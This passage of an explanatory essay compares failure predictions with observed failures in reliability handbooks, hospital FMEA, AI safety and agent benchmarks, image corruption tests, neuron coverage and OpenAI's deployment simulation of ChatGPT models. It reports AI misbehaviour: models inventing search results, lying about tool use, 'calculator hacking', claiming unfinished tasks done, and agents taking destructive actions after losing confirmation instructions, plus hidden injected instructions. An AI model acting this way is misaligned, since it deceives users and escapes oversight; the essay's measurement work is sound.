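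Among the commercial and aviation products that Peter and colleagues list, the measured time between failures ranged from about half the predicted time to 12 times the predicted time. Because the errors vary so much and can go in either direction, dividing every prediction by a typical error wouldn't make the predictions accurate.

Part of the explanation is that many failures don't come from the parts. In two surveys from the 1990s, parts caused only 22% and 16% of failures in electronic systems, and the other causes included design, manufacturing and software. The handbook also assumes that a part's failure rate stays constant as it ages, and it went out of date quickly. When engineers extrapolated an early edition's formula to a newer memory chip, they got a mean time between failures of 13 seconds.

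### Are the lists still useful for design?

Supporters of these methods respond to such comparisons by arguing that accurate prediction is not the main purpose. One supporter of the handbook wrote in 1990 that it "is not intended to predict field reliability". A help page from the software company PTC quotes a similar view, that the real benefit comes from analysing a design systematically and the absolute values matter less. On this view, a prediction can be wrong by a factor of 50 and still be worth making if it leads engineers to a better design.

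In the radio test, the predictions had some value for choosing between designs. The correlation between the predicted and observed rankings was about 0.54, and a buyer who picked the radio with the highest prediction would have got the second-best one. But with only nine radios, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance. In the larger army comparison, Jais and colleagues found that the predictions couldn't be used to compare systems.

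The handbook can also lead designers to work on the wrong problem. Peter and colleagues say it encourages designers to lower a part's steady temperature, when repeated heating and cooling often does more damage. They advocate a rival method, so they have a reason to stress this, but the poor rankings suggest they are right to doubt the handbook as a design guide.

The defence is stronger for FMEA. At the cancer centre, 25 of the 38 incidents were on the list, and five entries accounted for 18 of them. The unlisted incidents there were mostly delays and scheduling problems, and the unlisted incidents in Yang and colleagues' study also had low severity scores. The discussion also drew attention to a real weakness, which was that no second doctor routinely checked the tumour outline before treatment.

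This defence has limits. A list of what can go wrong with an antibiotic should surely include not giving it. The two groups in the London workshops agreed so little about the serious risks that it casts doubt on the idea that experts reliably catch them. At the cancer centre, the team listed only two failure modes for the decision to treat, but seven incidents came from that decision. None of these studies measured whether incidents became rarer after the analysis, and Potts and colleagues point out that the effect of the analysis would be difficult to separate from the effects of other changes a hospital makes.

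FMEA is therefore a reasonable way to find problems worth fixing, especially if the team also reads the incident reports. Gilmore and Rowbottom added four failure modes to their list after reading them.

### What AI safety benchmarks leave out

An AI safety benchmark is a standard set of tests for harmful or unsafe behaviour that usually produces a single score. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them and identified three main limitations.

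Most benchmarks cover only expected failures. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of the 210 benchmarks (81%) test for known risks in predetermined ways, such as with a fixed set of prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Another 33 search for new ways to trigger risks that researchers already understand. Only two look for behaviour that nobody had anticipated. These figures measure what researchers choose to test, not what share of real failures the benchmarks miss. If known risks cause nearly all the harm, 81% may be a sensible proportion.

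The scores are also a poor measure of risk. In 166 of the benchmarks, the main or only result is the share of tests that a model passes or fails. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. Most of the benchmarks measure neither severity nor frequency, while an FMEA team considers both, though it combines them in a questionable way.

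The third limitation is that benchmarks measure substitutes for harm, such as how often a model refuses a request. Yu and colleagues note that halving a model's toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm it causes.

They suggest a partial remedy, which is to multiply the share of test prompts that a model doesn't refuse by how common that kind of content is in real use. This is one term of the exposure equation. Their example uses refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, and frequencies from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Their formula gives these results:

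| Type of content | Test prompts refused | Share of real queries | Unrefused queries per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

(For the last two rows, Yu and colleagues print values equivalent to 1,150 and 120, which don't follow from the formula.)

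The model refuses sexual queries slightly more often than violent ones, but the estimated number of unrefused sexual queries is almost six times as high because sexual queries are much more common. These estimates are too high if the test prompts are harder than real queries, as Challenging Prompts are. An unrefused query also isn't necessarily harmful.

### Do agent safety benchmarks agree with one another?

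In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) catalogued 40 agent benchmarks and ran 12 models on four of them. The four covered harmful requests from users, malicious instructions hidden in web pages or other data, and agents that break rules to reach a goal.

The researchers compared the four rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if there is no agreement. W was 0.10, below the 0.25 that four random rankings would give on average, so there was no sign that a model that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others.

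Unlike the London workshops, which both looked for risks in the same service, these benchmarks measure different abilities. A model can be good at refusing harmful requests and bad at spotting hidden instructions, so accurate benchmarks of those two abilities will rank it differently. The disagreement is still a good reason not to call one model "safer" than another based on a single benchmark, but it doesn't show which of the four rankings, if any, matches the models' failures in use.

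Li and colleagues also found that the benchmarks focus more on outside threats, such as attackers and malicious users, than on problems that arise within the agent. For example, when an agent's conversation becomes too long and the software replaces earlier parts with a summary, the summary may leave out an instruction such as "confirm before acting". Li and colleagues cite real incidents in which agents took destructive actions after losing instructions this way. Like the omitted antibiotic doses, these failures are omissions from a routine process and don't involve an attacker.

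### Using incident records to check benchmarks

Gilmore and Rowbottom could improve their list because they had their hospital's incident reports. People who build AI safety benchmarks may not get that kind of feedback. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five benchmark developers between November 2025 and January 2026. The participants often didn't know whether anyone was using their benchmarks. Those who worked in industry said they didn't use published benchmarks for their own safety evaluations and relied instead on user logs, user feedback and deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave.

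Five people recruited through social media and the researchers' own contacts can't represent the whole field. But if their experience is common, the people with the best data on real failures and the people who publish benchmarks often don't share what they know.

The interviews also show why counting real failures can be difficult. One participant had built a mental health benchmark and found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm. His team needed several rounds of labelling and long group discussions.

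A company could repeat the hospital comparison by applying a benchmark's definition of harm to its own incidents. Two people would independently sort the recorded incidents into the benchmark's categories and count those that fit none of them. The company should fix the categories in advance, because people may be tempted to stretch them once they know the incidents. The same records could also supply a Good-Turing estimate.

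Anyone comparing a failure catalogue with real incidents should also check whether the benchmark has a test resembling each incident. For example, an agent that deletes files after losing the instruction to ask first would fit a category called "unsafe actions", but the benchmark would not have revealed the problem if all the tests in that category involved malicious users.

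## Do artificial image corruptions and neuron coverage predict errors on real images?

The hospital and radio studies had only a few dozen incidents or products to compare with the predictions. With image models, researchers can test hundreds of systems on both artificially damaged and real photographs, and check whether the first results predict the second. In the largest comparison, of 204 models, extra resistance to artificial noise, blur and weather often didn't carry over to new photographs. A 2025 study of street scenes found that resistance to artificial damage did carry over to real bad weather. The two studies used different kinds of real images, and only the first separated a model's resistance to damage from its general quality. Neither measured failures in use. There is even less evidence for neuron coverage, a version of code coverage for neural networks.

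### How a corruption benchmark works

The best-known corruption benchmark is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It takes photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and applies formulas that imitate 15 types of damage: three types of noise, four of blur, and snow, frost, fog, brightness, contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression. To imitate frost, for example, a program lays a partly transparent picture of frost over the photograph. Each type of damage has five severities, so 1,000 test photographs become 75,000 damaged ones.

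The usual score is a plain average over all corruption types and severities. Using it as a forecast requires the strong assumption that a deployed system will meet each type and severity equally often. Noise and blur make up seven of the 15 types, and so 47% of the score, while fog makes up about 7%, whether the camera is in a harbour or a desert. The designers also chose the severities. If they had made the strongest fog weaker, every model would have scored better, even with no change in real fog.

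### Separating robustness from ordinary accuracy

Models that do well on damaged photographs usually do well on undamaged ones too, which makes it difficult to compare how robust they are to change. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which one model's accuracy falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on new photographs, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is slightly more accurate on the new photographs, but its accuracy fell by 14 percentage points and the first model's by only 5. Ranking the models by accuracy on the new photographs therefore gives the wrong answer about which is more robust.

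Their solution is a measure called effective robustness, which is the accuracy beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy predicts:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is the accuracy of model $f$ on the standard test and $\text{acc}_2$ its accuracy on the new photographs. The function $\beta$ gives the accuracy on new photographs that one would expect from a standard model with the same ordinary accuracy. To find it, Taori and colleagues fitted a line to 78 models trained on ImageNet without any special robustness method. (They first converted the accuracies to log-odds, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100%, because the line then fits better.)

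EfficientNet-L2, the most accurate model in the study, labelled 88.3% of the ordinary photographs correctly. The line predicts a drop of 8.6 points on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that other researchers collected to reproduce the original test set. The actual drop was 7.5 points, so the model's effective robustness is 1.1 points. People label both sets about equally well, so harder photographs alone don't explain the drop.

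A model can have high effective robustness and still be a poor choice. Some models in the study had been trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a model. In a test on video frames, their accuracy was on average 6.7 points higher than expected. But this training also lowers ordinary accuracy. Adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, a common network, were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those video frames than the original. Taori and colleagues therefore also report this difference from the original model, which they call relative robustness.

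### Do artificial corruptions predict accuracy on new photographs?

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models in 213 conditions, including 38 variants of artificial corruption and several sets of unmodified photographs and video frames. They then checked whether models that did better on the corruptions also had higher effective robustness on the real images. They left the standard models out of this comparison because they had used those models to define the trend.

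The correlation was 0.24 for ImageNetV2 and −0.01 for ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes. It was higher for individual frames from two video collections, at 0.61 and 0.52. Taori and colleagues conclude that there is often little or no transfer from artificial to natural changes, although the video results are exceptions.

Three models from their results have almost the same ordinary accuracy, which makes the weak relationship easier to see:

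| Model | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Accuracy on corrupted photographs | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 76.1% | 41.6% | −0.8 points |
| ResNet-50, trained on distorted images (DeepAugment and AugMix) | 75.8% | 58.3% | −0.1 points |
| ResNet-152, trained on 11,000 classes of image | 76.2% | 47.3% | +2.1 points |

Training on distorted images raised accuracy on the corruptions by almost 17 points but changed accuracy on the new photographs by less than one point. The third model is 11 points worse than the second on the corruptions but more than two points better on the new photographs, so corruption scores rank these two models in the wrong order for the new photographs.

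Accuracy on the original ImageNet test was a much better predictor. Among the standard models, it explained almost all the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2, 95% on ObjectNet and on one video collection, and 83% on the other video collection. It ranks these models well but overestimates their accuracy on new images, since all of them did worse on ImageNetV2 than on the original test.

These results are from 2020, and today's image models differ in size and training from those in the study. The comparison casts doubt on corruption benchmarks for models of that period, but the exact correlations may not hold for current ones. Comparisons of newer models still need to account for ordinary accuracy.

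### A study of street scenes finds a strong correlation

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) studies semantic segmentation models, which assign every pixel to a class such as road or pedestrian. The models were trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs taken in ordinary weather, mostly in German cities. They were tested on artificially corrupted Cityscapes images and on ACDC, which shows similar scenes in real night, fog, rain and snow.

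The score for each class is the number of pixels that both the model and the human annotators assigned to it, divided by the number that either assigned to it. If each marks 100 pixels as road and they agree on 80, the score is 80/120, or 67%. The researchers averaged this score over the classes. They used only the middle severity because earlier work had found the lowest too weak and the highest too strong for such images.

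| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable substitute for real ones when comparing models, but not for every type of corruption. A model's worst score across the 15 corruptions predicted its ACDC score slightly better than its average score did.

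The results for individual corruptions raise doubts about why the average works. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. If corruption tests worked because they looked like the real condition, artificial fog should have been the better predictor. Artificial snow had the highest correlation, even though Agnihotri and colleagues point out that it looks different from real snow. One possible explanation is that many of these tests partly measure a model's general quality.

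The study also lists only 26 combinations of design and size trained on Cityscapes, many of them different sizes of the same design. If these were 26 independent models, the true correlation for fog could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.65, and the correlation for all corruptions from about 0.5 to 0.9. The positive overall result is therefore fairly secure, but there are too few models to compare frost and fog reliably.

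### Why do the two studies disagree?

The studies differ in how they measure robustness, what task the models perform and which real images they use.

Agnihotri and colleagues correlated raw scores, without subtracting the score that a model's results in ordinary weather would predict. In the data from Taori and colleagues, raw scores on ordinary and corrupted photographs rise together. AlexNet, an early network, gets 56.5% on ordinary photographs and 21.6% on corrupted ones, ResNet-50 gets 76.1% and 41.6%, and one of the best models gets 86.4% and 65.7%. Almost any two reasonable tests will correlate across models that differ this much in accuracy.

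In an earlier study of video, Gu and colleagues found correlations near 0.95 between robustness to colour changes and robustness across video frames. Taori and colleagues found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.5. They attribute the gap partly to their correction for ordinary accuracy, but they also used more carefully checked video frames, so the correction may not explain all of it.

The formula for partial correlation shows how much a correction might change the street-scene result. Let $r$ be the correlation between the artificial and real tests, and suppose that both tests have the same correlation $q$ with performance in ordinary weather. Then the correlation that remains after removing ordinary performance is

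$$\frac{r - q^2}{1 - q^2}.$$

With $r = 0.759$, the corrected correlation is 0.68 if $q$ is 0.5, 0.53 if $q$ is 0.7 and 0.33 if $q$ is 0.8. These values of $q$ are assumptions. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same research group, reports "some correlation" between ordinary performance and the worst corruption score, but on different images. So the correction would probably lower 0.759, but the remaining correlation might be moderate or weak.

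Which correlation matters depends on the test results a buyer has. A buyer who has only corruption scores can use the raw correlation, which is high for street scenes. But most buyers can also see the ordinary test results, so they need to know whether the corruption test adds predictive value beyond those. The same question came up with code coverage, which added little once Inozemtseva and Holmes held the size of the test suite fixed.

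The correlation depends on the kind of real image, even when the measure and the task stay the same. Among the classifiers that Taori and colleagues tested, it was about zero for ObjectNet and 0.61 for video frames. In the street-scene study, it was 0.270 for night and 0.867 for snow. Artificial snow and blur probably don't predict errors on ACDC and ImageNetV2 equally well, because ACDC contains the sort of weather that some corruptions are meant to imitate, while ImageNetV2 differs from the original test set in ways that nobody has fully described.

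The effect of the task is unknown, because neither study tested both classification and segmentation. To find out, researchers could calculate effective robustness for the street-scene models and test classifiers on real photographs of fog and snow.

### The choice of corruptions changes the result

Taori and colleagues also calculated the correlations for each corruption separately, this time using effective robustness for both the artificial and the real images. The last column refers to a stricter video test, in which a model must label a frame and up to 20 similar neighbouring frames correctly.

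| Artificial corruption | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | Single video frames | Neighbouring video frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Fog | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04 | −0.64 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.71 |

Brightness is the best predictor of the three for new photographs, and noise is the best for consistency between neighbouring frames. Models that were more robust to artificial fog than expected tended to do worse than expected on neighbouring frames. The adversarially trained models may explain this. Small differences between frames have little effect on them, but Taori and colleagues found that they perform poorly when contrast changes, and fog reduces contrast.

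Even how the images are stored may affect the correlation. For brightness, the correlation with ImageNetV2 was 0.56 using the public ImageNet-C files, but 0.34 when Taori and colleagues applied the corruption in memory. They tested both versions because JPEG compression of the saved files can affect accuracy.

In 2021, researchers built a benchmark called ImageNet-Syn2Nat to try to improve the choice of corruptions. They grouped corruptions into categories by how much they overlap, and found that the number of categories in a benchmark, the balance among them and the total number of corruptions all matter. A benchmark with five similar types of noise, for example, in effect counts noise five times. They report that their method makes corruption scores correlate better with robustness to real changes.

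Researchers still need to test a selection like this on real images they did not use to develop it. With dozens of corruptions and only a few sets of real photographs, some combination of corruptions will fit those photographs well by chance.

A good predictor can also stop working once developers train for it. Taori and colleagues found that models trained on brightness changes had no substantial effective robustness on new photographs, even though brightness was one of the better predictors. Another model, trained on images with altered colour saturation, lost only 1 point of accuracy under that corruption, while a model without this training lost 12. On video, they lost 18 and 19 points respectively. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, note that several new ways of altering training images have greatly improved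 scores on ImageNet-C, but that how those alterations relate to the test corruptions is poorly understood. Higher scores may therefore partly reflect how similar the training images were to the test images.

### Photographs chosen because a model failed on them

Test designers can use real photographs that a model gets wrong, rather than artificially corrupted ones. ImageNet-A's designers downloaded many labelled photographs and kept those that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

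ImageNet-A's designers used ResNet-50 to choose the photographs. Taori and colleagues found that this selection produced a sharp bend in the results at ResNet-50's own accuracy. Models with lower ordinary accuracy than ResNet-50 did little better on ImageNet-A than guessing, which would be right 0.5% of the time. Above that level, each extra point of ordinary accuracy brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A.

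They cite a similar case with text, a test called Swag, which researchers built by filtering out questions that existing models found easy. At publication, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later a new model, BERT, scored 86%. A test of this kind exaggerates both how badly the models used for filtering perform on real images or text and how much later models have improved on them.

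### From test sets to deployed systems

All these studies compare one test set with another. ImageNetV2 and ACDC contain real photographs, so they are more realistic than artificial fog, but researchers still selected the images. Taori and colleagues chose their sets because other researchers already used them widely, and they expect there are other natural changes that none of these sets includes. A car maker therefore can't determine from a correlation with ACDC how often its vision system will make errors on the road.

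To estimate that rate, the car maker would also need to know how often its cars encounter each condition. A different mix of conditions could change which model is better, as with the airline's two booking assistants.

Mislabelled pixels are errors by the model, but many will not cause the car to fail. If the model slightly misplaces the edge of the road in one frame and corrects it in the next, the car may drive normally. Missing a few pixels on a distant pedestrian may have much worse consequences, although it barely changes the average score.

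### What neuron coverage measures

Corruption benchmarks grade a model by its answers. Neuron coverage grades a set of test images by how much of the network they activate. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, called neurons, each of which calculates a number and passes it on. *DeepXplore* (2017), the paper that introduced the measure, counts a neuron as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test image:

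$$\text{neuron coverage} = \frac{\text{neurons that exceed the threshold at least once}}{\text{all neurons}}$$

Neuron coverage is based on code coverage, which is of little use here because almost any image makes a network run the same lines of code. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes neuron coverage as the neural-network version of statement coverage, a common form of code coverage. DeepXplore also uses neuron coverage to guide a search, altering images to activate more neurons and, at the same time, to make several networks disagree about the label. When networks disagree, at least one is wrong, so testers can find errors without labelling every image themselves.

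However, the analogy with code is weak. Low code coverage means the tests did not run much of the code, but a neuron is not a separate instruction, and a wrong label usually depends on the combined outputs of many neurons. Two photographs can push the same neurons above the threshold by different amounts and receive different labels. Activating every neuron once therefore leaves most combinations of outputs untested.

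Neuron coverage also varies greatly between experiments. In DeepXplore's tests, all 10,000 test images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. But *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered almost 100%. Differences in networks and thresholds could explain this. A neuron whose highest output is 0.2 counts as covered with a threshold of 0 but not with a threshold of 0.25. Where 25 random inputs reach nearly full coverage, the measure can't show whether a test set was chosen carefully. The 2019 paper also reports that testers could still find unusual behaviour after coverage had reached 100%.

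### Do finer coverage measures work better?

Researchers have responded with more demanding measures. K-multisection coverage divides the range of each neuron's output during training into equal sections and counts how many the test images reach. If a neuron's output ranged from 0 to 10 and there are five sections, test images that produce outputs of 1, 3 and 9 cover three of them, or 60%. Boundary coverage counts outputs outside the training range, such as 12. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes six measures in this family and provides a tool that calculates them all. Surprise adequacy, a different approach, estimates how much a test image differs from the training data.

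These measures are harder to satisfy, but a higher score doesn't show that a test set finds more of the errors that matter, or that the network is more reliable. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives its main result in its title. Researchers in such studies also measure robustness with test inputs, so even a strong correlation would not have linked coverage to failures in use.

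Despite this criticism, *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still introduces neuron coverage with the argument from code coverage, that tests which run more of an ordinary program's statements are more likely to find its problems. But even for ordinary programs, the link between code coverage and bugs after release is uncertain.

The measures are also hard to extend to language models. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* criticises one of the more elaborate measures because it assumes that each layer simply feeds the next, and so doesn't suit networks with attention, the mechanism on which most current language models depend. A simple count of active neurons is still possible, but the model generates its reply one piece at a time and runs the network again for each, so a single long conversation gives every neuron thousands of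 chances to exceed the threshold.

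## Do deliberately hard prompts predict how often language models misbehave in use?

The image studies compared one test set with another because nobody had counted the models' errors in use. OpenAI can count them for ChatGPT, and its 2026 study of deployment simulation compared two kinds of test with the misbehaviour rates it later measured in ChatGPT. Challenging Prompts uses conversations that OpenAI collected because earlier models handled them badly. Deployment simulation has an unreleased model answer a random sample of recent conversations. In the 13 cases where a type of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, Challenging Prompts predicted the direction correctly in 7 and deployment simulation in 12. But the simulation's rate forecasts for the newest model were no better overall than assuming that this model would misbehave as often as the previous one.

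### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they reply. The researchers included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out Enterprise customers, conversations with attached files, and everything from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The results therefore apply mainly to ordinary chat.

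The study tracks 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search or claiming to have finished a task. To forecast how often a new model will do these things, the researchers follow five steps:

1. They pick a user's message at random from recent conversations with the current model, keep the conversation up to that point and delete the rest.
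2. The new model writes the next reply, in software that imitates the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't on the list yet.
4. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades each reply in every category. The share of replies that misbehave is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader checks the new model's real conversations, and the researchers compare the two rates.

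The random sample accounts for the exposure shares, even for requests that no catalogue author would have thought of. The forecast still depends on people asking the new model for the same things as the old one, and on the model behaving the same way in the simulation as in the live product.

The simulation covers only one reply, so it misses anything that develops as the user and the new model respond to each other. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in early experiments and saw no meaningful improvement.

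### Two simpler forecasts

Challenging Prompts exist for nine of the 11 kinds of disallowed content, and the ratio between a model's failure rate on them and its rate in production varies widely by kind. GPT-5.4 failed 16.9% of the prompts about graphic violence, about 1,200 times its rate in production. It failed 6.7% of those about sexual content, about 60 times its rate in production, so no single conversion factor could work for both.

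Williams and colleagues therefore convert the scores with a separate line for each category:

$$\log(\text{production rate}) = \alpha \log(\text{share of prompts failed}) + \beta$$

If $\alpha$ is 1, a model that fails twice as many prompts should misbehave twice as often in use. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, its rate should rise by only about 40%. The researchers estimated $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the three models before GPT-5.4. Any two points determine a line, so three models provide very little evidence that the relationship is a line.

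The other simple forecast, which uses no test, is that the new model's rate in each category will equal the previous model's rate in production.

### Predicting rises and falls

There are 27 cases in which one can compare Challenging Prompts with production, because the nine categories each went through three changes of model. In 13 of them, the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Both methods predicted the right direction in seven of the 13. These are the other six:

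| Category | Change of model | Misbehaviour per 100,000 real turns | Challenging Prompts failed | Simulated rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 0.1 → 2.0 | 0% → 0% | 0.7 → 1.3 |
| Extremism | GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 2.0 → 0.8 | 0% → 0% | 1.9 → 1.3 |
| Extremism | GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 0.8 → 4.6 | 0% → 0% | 0.8 → 1.3 |
| Violent wrongdoing | GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 35.2 → 19.7 | 1.8% → 4.1% | 26.1 → 14.3 |
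| Violent wrongdoing | GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 24.9 → 15.9 | 2.1% → 2.9% | 26.2 → 15.9 |
| Sexual content | GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 53.0 → 88.7 | 6.6% → 3.9% | 56.2 → 37.8 |

The simulation was right in the first five rows and wrong in the last. Its whole advantage over Challenging Prompts therefore comes from those five cases, three of which are about extremism.

All four models passed every extremism prompt, so their scores could not predict whether the production rate would rise or fall. The measured rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 turns. The test was probably too small. It appears to have had 53 prompts, because GPT-5.5 and the three GPT-5.6 models later passed 92.5%, 96.2% or 98.1% of the extremism prompts, which match 49, 51 and 52 passes out of 53. If a model's true failure rate on such prompts rose tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, it would still pass all 53 about 59% of the time.

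However, the simulation's extremism forecasts also depend on very few cases. One and two offending replies in about 200,000 would give the published rates of 0.8 and 1.3 per 100,000, after the study's standard adjustment for small counts. If the simulations were about that size, each of the three correct forecasts depended on a difference of roughly one reply. The two rows on violent wrongdoing are better evidence because, by the same calculation, they involve differences of more than 20 replies. In both, the model failed more of the hard prompts than its predecessor but caused fewer problems in use.

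Overall, then, the simulation was probably better at predicting direction, but 12 against 7 makes the difference look more certain than it is. Without the extremism rows, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10. In the 14 cases where the production rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the prompts did slightly better, with 9 correct directions to the simulation's 8. (Williams and colleagues also looked at all 20 categories, including those without Challenging Prompts. The simulation predicted 84% of the larger changes correctly.)

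Challenging Prompts did not do well either. Its predictions were right in 7 of 13 cases, while predicting a rise every time would have been right in 8.

Even those seven successes depend on which version of the scores one uses. According to the study, GPT-5.2 failed 2.1% of the prompts about hate and 0.9% of those about sexual content involving minors, while GPT-5.4 failed 5.7% and 3.4%. Production rates also rose in both categories, so both count as successes. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card of April 2026 gives GPT-5.2's failure rates as 7.3% and 5.2%, with GPT-5.4's unchanged. With those figures both scores fell, and Challenging Prompts would have been right in only 5 of the 13 cases. OpenAI retests earlier models for each card, often in newer versions, and warns that the results vary. It also changes its policies, graders and prompts over time, so a difference of a few percentage points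 between two models may come from the testing rather than from the models.

### Predicting the rate

The study made its most careful rate forecasts for GPT-5.4. This table shows some of them, in cases of misbehaviour per 100,000 turns:

| Category | Real rate | Simulation | Converted from Challenging Prompts | Previous model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 88.7 |
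| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | – | 267.7 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | – | 65.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | – | 11.0 |

The simulation's forecasts were more accurate than the converted prompt scores in six of the nine categories that have such scores. The converted scores gave reasonable forecasts in most categories but were far too low in two. GPT-5.2 failed 7.7% of the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, which covers help with crimes such as fraud, and GPT-5.4 failed none. The real rate barely changed between the two models, but the fitted line forecast 0.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, about 16 times too low. For extremism, the forecast was at least 30 times too low.

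Using GPT-5.2's production rates as the prediction for GPT-5.4 would have been more accurate than converting the Challenging Prompts scores in five of the nine categories, and would never have been wrong by much more than a factor of five. On the whole, then, a company that already measured how often its current model misbehaves would have learned nothing extra about GPT-5.4's rates from the converted scores.

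Deployment simulation also struggled to beat the previous model's rates. The researchers had preregistered this comparison, which means that they published their hypotheses and methods of analysis in advance. They scored each forecast with a standard formula, the negative log-likelihood:

$$-\left[\,r \log p + (1-r)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

Here $p$ is the forecast rate and $r$ is the actual rate. A lower score is better, and the best possible forecast is $p = r$. The simulation had the lower score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average over all 20 was slightly worse (p-value 0.66), so there is no evidence that it was better.

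This average depends mostly on a few common kinds of misbehaviour, because the formula gives little weight to rare ones. The simulation did much better than the previous rate on lying about tools, but worse by almost exactly the same amount on fabricated facts. Its advantage on extremism counted about one seventieth as much as its advantage on lying about tools. A team that worries most about rare, severe failures would need to weight the categories differently.

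Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91, on logarithmic scales, between forecast and real rates across 60 forecasts, one for each category and each of the three later models. A high correlation is unsurprising because the categories differ enormously in how common they are, and almost any sensible forecast will have fabricated facts near the top and extremism near the bottom. Calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 when the previous model's rates are used as the forecast. The median error is roughly a factor of 1.5 for both.

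OpenAI answers that a forecast matters most when something changes. This is a fair point, because the previous-rate forecast can never predict a new problem. The simulation was closer than the previous-rate forecast in eight of the 11 categories where GPT-5.4's rate differed from GPT-5.2's by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only three of the other nine.

But one can sort the categories this way only after the release. The nine stable categories are by definition those where the previous rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the new one, so the split favours the previous rate in that group and the simulation in the other 11. Before release, a manager has to decide whether to believe a predicted change without knowing which group the category belongs to.

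### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it were running a search. OpenAI first saw this with GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the forecast implied a fall of about 85%, when in fact the rate more than tripled.

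To find out where such errors come from, the researchers ran an extra simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered a sample of its own users' conversations. This lets them split the error in two:

$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{real rate}} = \frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{rate on its own users' conversations}} \times \frac{\text{rate on its own users' conversations}}{\text{real rate}}$$

The first fraction compares two simulations of the same model, so it measures the effect of using conversations from GPT-5.2's users. The second compares a simulation with the live product on the same kind of conversations, so it measures how unrealistic the simulation is. The two errors can partly cancel. If these older conversations make a forecast 50% too high and the unrealistic simulation halves it, the result is only 25% too low.

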